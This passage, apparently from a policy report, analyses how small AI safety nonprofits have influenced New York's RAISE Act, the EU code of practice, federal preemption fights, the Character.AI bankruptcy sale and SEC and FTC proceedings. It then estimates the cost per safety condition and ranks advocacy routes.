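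| Issue | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, including suspected ones | 15 days, confirmed ones only | 72 hours, including suspected ones |
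| Dangerous behaviour that injures nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Legislators also won a state office to oversee the law, funded by the large developers, and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures "in detail". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes Gounardes calling the result "the strongest law in the country". It is somewhat stronger than California's SB 53 on reporting and oversight. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts and are in California's law. Neither version gives nonprofits a right to sue.

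The governor's changes closely match industry's requests. AI companies had been urging her to make the bill more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that the local industry association, Tech:NYC, had asked for the same thing and recently held a fundraiser for Hochul. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step".

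That doesn't prove the lobbying caused the rewrite. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul went further than Tech:NYC wanted, since it had preferred some of the original bill's language. The bill's supporters had also raised money for her, including $250,000 at an event held by Bores. Some opponents wanted no law at all. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) asked Hochul to reject the bill, partly because it would add to a "patchwork" of state rules. She granted neither that request nor the one from more than 150 parents who, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, asked her to sign the bill unchanged.

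President Trump was also threatening states that regulated AI, and copying a law California had already passed gave Hochul some protection against the charge that New York was adding to the patchwork of state laws. Judging by the public evidence, the credit for restoring the 72-hour deadline belongs to the legislators rather than to any nonprofit.

California's compromise thus weakened New York's law. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and had suddenly become a ceiling. Once one large state has a law that companies can accept, they can propose the same text in other states. A group deciding how much to concede in the first state should therefore also consider how its concessions could weaken laws elsewhere. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and it takes effect on January 1,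 2027.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets only broad duties for the companies behind general-purpose models, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks". A code of practice spells out how to meet them. Companies do not have to sign it, but those that refuse must find another way to show the AI Office that they comply.

The AI Office asked 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants registered. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments on each. They published the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

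People from small nonprofits helped lead the drafting. Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center in Berlin, was a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Both served as individual experts and did not represent their employers. Such a role gives far more say over wording than a written comment does, but a nonprofit can hardly count on getting one, since the AI Office chose people for their expertise.

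#### Risk assessment and outside evaluation

The first draft's list of systemic risks included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies always had to assess the first three and harmful manipulation, but discrimination had moved to a list of risks they might consider. Civil rights groups objected. The final code kept the four mandatory risks, but it also requires companies to search systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

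AI safety groups thus did better than civil rights groups. Their lobbying may have had little to do with this, because Bengio and several other chairs had worked on catastrophic risks for years.

The code's first draft called for independent experts to test models but left much open about when and how. The final code requires independent evaluators as well as the company's own tests, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions could prove generous, since the company makes the initial judgement on both. The rule still goes further than SB 53 and RAISE, which only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

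#### Complaints about access

In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* that AI companies had been invited to special workshops with the chairs. They said civil society mostly took part in large online meetings, where participants could submit questions and vote for one another's.

The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It explained that the companies would have to follow the code, and it promised to share the minutes with other participants. The Act also lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". The workshops were not secret, but the complaint about unequal access remains valid, because reading minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for being able to answer a company's claim about what is technically feasible.

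Not all companies liked the code, either. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

#### Later changes to the EU rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026. It proposed new dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to those dates in May 2026.

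The delay did not change the legal duties that the code covers. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What survived the bargaining

These groups made it easier for officials to do what they had already decided to attempt, as Hall and Deardorff would predict. No group had to win over a hostile official. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes already wanted a law, and the AI Act required the AI Office to have a code. Newsom had said publicly that he wanted safety rules, even as he vetoed some.

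Disclosure requirements survived almost everywhere, but most limits on what companies could do were dropped. Both states removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and a requirement for independent audits. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a company that already has one. An auditor might find that the company isn't following its plan, and a ban could block the release of a product it has spent billions on.

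The European drafters probably kept outside evaluation because they started from a stronger position. The AI Act already obliged companies to test their models and reduce systemic risks, so the companies could dispute the details but not remove the obligation. American advocates were bargaining over whether there would be a law at all, and a governor could veto it. A group in that position has to decide which provisions it will not give up, even if keeping them means losing the bill.

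### Stopping Congress from barring state laws

This work on state laws would have had little effect if Congress had barred states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. In the Senate, supporters first tied the ban to federal broadband money, then tried to save it by shortening it to five years and adding exceptions. After that deal collapsed, senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

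AI safety groups had campaigned against the proposed ban, but so had children's safety organisations, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors. Allies that powerful could probably have won without the smaller groups. The smaller groups may have helped to bring the ban to these allies' attention, since it was a short provision in a bill of about a thousand pages. Congress's usual reluctance to act also helped the groups this time, because they were defending powers that states already had.

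Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn but failed to get one into the annual defence bill, as Dayen noted. On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, according to Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and agencies to look for ways to withhold funds from states that had them, but it could not repeal the laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the group that complained about Google Buzz, argues that no president or agency can repeal a state law, and has contested every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

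In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Advocates had lost audit requirements in both California and New York, so they had some reason to consider the trade. But House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

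By early December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, including a revised bill from Trahan. Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the Democrats' gains in November make a broad ban less likely, though they could also bring a national standard. If that standard replaced state laws, its drafters would have to decide whether to start from SB 53 or restore some of what California and New York gave up.

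## How much leverage AI safety advocates can expect

A group that wants a strong national AI law could spend its next $300,000 lobbying Congress or trying to influence a decision about a single company. The better choice depends on leverage, meaning the influence the group can expect per unit of money or effort.

### The argument for high leverage

The claim that small groups have high leverage over decisions about AI companies rests on five premises:

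1. The decision is still open when the group gets involved.
2. The official has the legal power to change the outcome and is genuinely unsure what to do.
3. The group supplies something that nobody else would have supplied.
4. The company carries out the change.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost, including any backlash.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding in a particular case, the chance that all five held would be about 17%.

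Companies and officials have often settled the main terms before anyone else hears about a case, so a decision may look open when it isn't. But terms can also change late. OpenAI dropped its restructuring plan four months after announcing it, and negotiators worked out the rule on safety decisions in the last few months of talks. A group can also look for cases before officials announce them by filing public records requests, which cost almost nothing. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, July 2026) reports that one such request got California's attorney general to confirm an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

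An official seldom has both clear legal power and real doubt about what to do. One with clear power and firm views will act without a nonprofit's help, while one who doubts his own authority may avoid a fight. Delaware's attorney general says that from the start of her review she wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come first, which would leave advocates little to change. But officials who are set on acting must still decide how much to demand. Public support might make them hold out longer against a rich company, though no public record shows that it did in OpenAI's case.

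The most important cases also attract the most people, which makes it hard to contribute anything new. By May 2026, a congressional committee and ten attorneys general were already asking about Sam Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI (*OpenAI Report Card*), so a nonprofit's letter about them would have added little. Original testing is more promising. When the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt, a coalition of states told the court about a chatbot that had posed as a therapist and promised a tester privacy. Forty attorneys general's offices could have run that test themselves, but according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), it was run by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America.

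Even a condition the company has agreed to may change nothing. A year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain could confirm OpenAI's compliance with only five of its 20 conditions. Courts may be little help, since, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, legal scholars had found no case in which a Delaware public benefit corporation was held liable for failing its mission. Still, some conditions work without court enforcement. OpenAI appointed a second outside director by the deadline, perhaps because anyone could check whether it had.

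OpenAI's subpoenas showed that a campaign can take up far more of a group's time than it planned. Even a large burden is small compared with the harm advanced AI might do, but that comparison would justify almost any campaign, however unlikely it was to work. A group therefore also needs at least a rough estimate of its chances.

### What a condition might cost

Suppose a group spends $300,000 trying to get an attorney general to impose one safety condition. The campaign raises the chance of the condition from 20% to 25%, and companies carry out half of such conditions. The campaign therefore raises the chance that a company carries out the condition by 2.5 percentage points (5 × 50%), at an expected cost of $12 million per condition carried out ($300,000 ÷ 2.5%).

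| Change to the example | Price per condition that takes effect |
|---|---|
| None | $12 million |
| The campaign costs $100,000 | $4 million |
| The campaign costs $1 million | $40 million |
| The chance rises from 20% to 40% | $3 million |
| The chance rises from 20% to 21% | $60 million |
| Companies carry out 90% of conditions | $6.7 million |
| Companies carry out 10% of conditions | $60 million |
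| All three numbers are favourable | $560,000 |
| All three numbers are unfavourable | $1 billion |

None of these numbers is absurd, yet the highest price is 1,800 times the lowest. The group knows only what it spent. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 proceedings with a campaign and another 1,100 without one to reliably distinguish a 25% success rate from a 20% one, but OpenAI has restructured in this way only once.

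The calculation also leaves out spending by other groups. If three groups each spent $300,000 and together raised the chance by five points, the real price would be $36 million, though each group could believe it was $12 million. The calculation also ignores effects on other conditions. If a single group's campaign raised the chance of one condition by five points but lowered the chance of a second, equally valuable condition by two, the net gain would be three points and the price $20 million. Finally, some companies would have taken the same precaution without being told to.

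Whether $12 million is a good price depends on how much the condition reduces risk. Cutting the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000 would be worth $100 million, but cutting it by one in a million would be worth only $1 million, and nobody can measure risks that small.

The arithmetic is more useful for choosing between plans than for deciding whether a campaign is worthwhile. If the group spent another $60,000 checking whether the company kept its promise, and this raised the share of conditions it met from 50% to 75%, the price would fall to $9.6 million. Monitoring is dull and brings little publicity, so groups may well do too little of it.

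### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and asked the court to let it auction its assets. The platform held the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

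Bankruptcy courts mainly hear people with money or legal rights at stake, such as creditors. A nonprofit that the company owes nothing would normally have to file an amicus brief or give its evidence to someone the judge has to hear. That could be an attorney general or the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the judge when a company wants to sell personal data.

The states had to keep pressing. They and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman, but the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company wrote in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that the court approved the auction procedure on November 4. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's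 user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set.

The US Trustee appointed an ombudsman on November 18. By then Character.AI had picked an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was incorporated the day before and whose financial backer the company wanted to keep secret. The coalition, now 42 attorneys general, asked the judge to reject the terms or at least keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of the sale, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

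Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, up from its opening offer of $10 million in cash. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

The exclusion of the children's data matches part of what the states requested and came after their request, so they were very probably a cause. The ombudsman and bad publicity may also have contributed, and the company credited nobody. The states also wanted the court to withhold AI models trained on the sensitive data, but the buyer is getting the models. Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it.

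The consumer groups deserve less of the credit, but their test was ready at the right time. The states quoted it on October 14, two days after the bankruptcy filing, so the groups must have run it before anyone needed it. The entire process was due to take eight weeks, too little time for a small group to design and run a study.

States have won similar limits before. When the toy retailer Toysmart failed in 2000, the FTC and dozens of states opposed the sale of its customer list, which the company eventually destroyed. In 2015 states kept most of RadioShack's customer data out of its bankruptcy sale. These well-known cases can't show how often objections succeed, because people remember the victories. All of them also concern personal data. Advocates would find much less support in bankruptcy law for an objection if a bankrupt developer were selling a model that could help someone build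 a weapon.

### Share offerings

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC, whose staff read it, send questions and wait for amendments. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contained the usual clause delaying the sale until the registration takes effect, normally on a date the SEC chooses. The staff can therefore delay an offering, but only to make the company disclose more, and they can't block it on the grounds that the company's product is dangerous.

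Outsiders can write to the SEC at any time, but it doesn't have to reply and doesn't collect their letters in a public docket. The SEC publishes its correspondence with a company going public only after the offering has taken effect. As a result, it is almost impossible to tell how often outside letters change a filing. A company can also begin the process confidentially, as OpenAI did in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

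SpaceX, which owns xAI, faced several objections before it went public:

- SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked the SEC in May to check the company's finances. In June it complained that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.
- Two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits warned investors about xAI's "unpriced risks", in a letter described on the website of Encode.
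- Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the sale, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*.

SpaceX shares began trading on June 12, just over three weeks after the public filing, and the company raised a record $75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The objections evidently did not cause a long delay. They might have changed some disclosures, which anyone could check by comparing the amended filings with the SEC's questions.

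In OpenAI's case, ten attorneys general wrote to the SEC in May, worried that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI later asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks of being controlled by a charity. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, point out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Investors would want to know this, but the coalition was asking for more disclosure while the SEC was proposing to require less from the most valuable companies.

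Even full disclosure might not make anyone safer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can meet its duty to investors by describing such a danger and then carry on as before. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. The disclosures do help critics indirectly. If a company plays down a danger in public after describing it to investors, an attorney general can pursue the obvious contradiction. The nonprofits that sued in November quoted what Anthropic had told investors.

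### Settlements open to public comment

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could end in a consent order, in which a company accepts restrictions without admitting that it broke the law. When the FTC settles a case through its internal procedure, it publishes the proposed order and takes comments for 30 days. It can then withdraw, change or finalise the order, but it usually finalises it as proposed, because its lawyers have already bargained over every clause and a change could reopen the negotiations.

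The FTC can avoid the comment period by settling in federal court. The states in the Character.AI case cited two FTC orders that made companies destroy AI models built with improperly obtained data. The order against the photo app Everalbum went through public comment, but the one against WW International, the owner of Weight Watchers, was a court settlement and did not. Because there may be no comment period, a small group would do better to send the FTC its proposed terms during the investigation.

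Consent orders can also be short-lived. In 2024 the FTC finalised one against Rytr, an AI writing service, over a tool that generated fake reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

Outsiders have stronger rights in antitrust settlements with the Justice Department. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires the department to publish the proposed settlement, take comments for at least 60 days and answer them. A judge must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. Judges nearly always approve, though comments sometimes lead to small changes. More than 30,000 people and organisations commented on the Microsoft settlement of 2001, and the parties revised parts of it without changing its basic design. In 2019 a judge heard witnesses for medical and consumer groups opposed to the merger of the pharmacy chain CVS and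 the insurer Aetna, but approved the settlement.

An AI safety group would have another problem in an antitrust case, because the judge would be considering how a merger affects competition. The group could argue that the merger would leave fewer companies able to check each other's safety claims, but it could not expect the judge to require safety tests just because the merging companies build dangerous models.

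### The EU AI Office

On paper, the EU's AI Office is an ideal target for advocates. It can inspect models, restrict their sale, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it has no long record of decisions to defend.

Outside groups have few ways to influence how the EU's AI Office regulates general-purpose models. Most nonprofits can't use its complaint channels for these models, and the AI Act does not require the office to invite comments before it acts against a developer. The Act does create a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A nonprofit can't issue an alert, but alerts must give reasons and facts, so it can publish test results or send them to the experts, who might use them. It could also work with a business that builds on the model, since such businesses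 can complain to the office.

No useful record of success exists yet, because the office gained its enforcement powers so recently. Early evidence from a small group could shape how the office treats later cases, but the office could also spend years requesting documents and never restrict a model.

### Comparing the routes

The table ranks the routes for a group of about five people who are mainly worried about catastrophic risks. The order is a judgement, and routes ranked next to each other differ only slightly. For a privacy group, data protection complaints and asset sales would rank near the top.

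| Rank | Route | Openness to a small group | Legal hook | Rivals for attention | Durability of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helping to draft a state bill | High, with a willing legislator | Strong: can create new duties | Industry lobbyists, other advocates | High, unless Congress overrides it |
| 2 | State review of a restructuring | Low: letters only | Strong: the state can sue to block it | Competitors, large coalitions | Medium: the state must enforce it |
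| 3 | Comment on a federal rule | High: the agency must answer serious points | Strong, but few binding AI rules exist | Mostly industry | High: repeal needs a new rulemaking |
| 4 | Complaint to an attorney general | High, but no right to a decision | Medium: broad consumer law, narrow SB 53 | Other complaints and major incidents | Medium to high, if a court orders changes |
| 5 | Evidence for the EU AI Office | Low | Strong: it can restrict a model | Developers, who deal with it directly | Untested |
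| 6 | Evidence for states opposing an asset sale | Low: mostly through officials | Strong on personal data only | Creditors and bidders | High for data left out of the sale |
| 7 | Amicus brief | Medium: often needs permission | Depends on somebody else's case | Sometimes dozens of briefs | High, if it shapes a precedent |
| 8 | Comment on an FTC consent order | High, for 30 days | Medium: the terms are already agreed | Varies with publicity | Medium: the FTC can cancel it |
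| 9 | Letter to the SEC on a share offering | Low: no right to a reply | Weak: disclosure only | Investors, senators, states | Low: disclosure restricts nothing |
| 10 | Comment on an antitrust settlement | High, for 60 days | Weak on safety | Competitors and customers | High: a court order |
| 11 | GDPR complaint | Medium: usually needs an affected person | Strong on personal data only | A long backlog | Medium |
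| 12 | Clean Air Act suit | Low without free lawyers and local members | Strong on pollution only | Few | High, for one site |
| 13 | Suit to stop new AI models | Low without lawyers and standing | Weak: no law bans the models | Few, with heavy publicity | High, but a win is very unlikely |

State bills are the best opportunity for small groups because a few people can do much of the drafting, and the resulting law binds every company above its threshold. A restructuring review gives officials unusually strong bargaining power, but such reviews seldom happen, so a group can't base its yearly plans on them. OpenAI's share offering could lead to another review if the nonprofit has to give up any rights.

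Federal rulemaking would rank first if Congress passed one of the bills now before it and directed an agency to write the detailed rules. The lawsuit to stop new models ranks last because a judge is very unlikely to order a halt.

### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics worry that advocates lend legitimacy to weak deals. An attorney general can point to a coalition's letters as proof that he listened, and a coalition that has won a few clauses has a reason to praise an agreement that lacks many more it needed. Groups can reduce this risk by publishing what they failed to get and by making further requests later. EyesOnOpenAI went back to California's attorney general in May 2026 to ask for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the board's independence, according to the Economic Security Project. Refusing to take part would avoid the problem, but it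 would leave the company and the officials to write the safety terms by themselves.

Campaigns may also harden opposition. The super PAC Leading the Future appeared after two years of fights over state AI bills. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list everything that might go wrong in IPO filings, so this is weak evidence that a backlash is coming, and a small nonprofit is a less tempting target than Anthropic. AI companies would also have fought costly rules whoever proposed them. The risk is more serious for a group whose extreme demands turn officials against its moderate allies.

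Safety rules may help the largest companies, which can spread compliance costs over more customers. SB 53 partly avoids this by putting its heaviest duties on large developers. Conditions on only one company, however, help its competitors. Musk and Meta both had commercial reasons to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and Aguilar and Bracy acknowledge that OpenAI now works under constraints its rivals don't have. If OpenAI held back a dangerous model and a competitor released a similar one a month later, OpenAI's decision would only have delayed the risk to the public.

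A restricted company may, however, want the same limits on everyone else. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Advocates had lost both provisions in earlier bills. OpenAI may have been sincere, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation and burden its rivals. Either way, a condition on one company is more useful to an advocacy group if the group uses it to argue for a general law.

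The hardest objection to answer is that the money and people could do more elsewhere. Elections decide who holds office, and November's results may have done more to protect state AI laws than years of letters. But $300,000 could pay a lawyer to work on state bills for more than a year, and it is only 2% of what Public First spent on Alex Bores, who lost. American charities also can't legally campaign for candidates, so donors could not move all their grants into elections.

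A talented safety researcher may well achieve more at an AI developer than by writing complaints for a nonprofit. Employees see a model months before the public does, can sometimes delay its release, and are paid by the company rather than by donors. They can also lose their jobs, as the researchers who wrote to OpenAI's safety committee did. A lawyer who can draft bills probably has more to offer outside, for example by drafting whistleblower protections for company employees.
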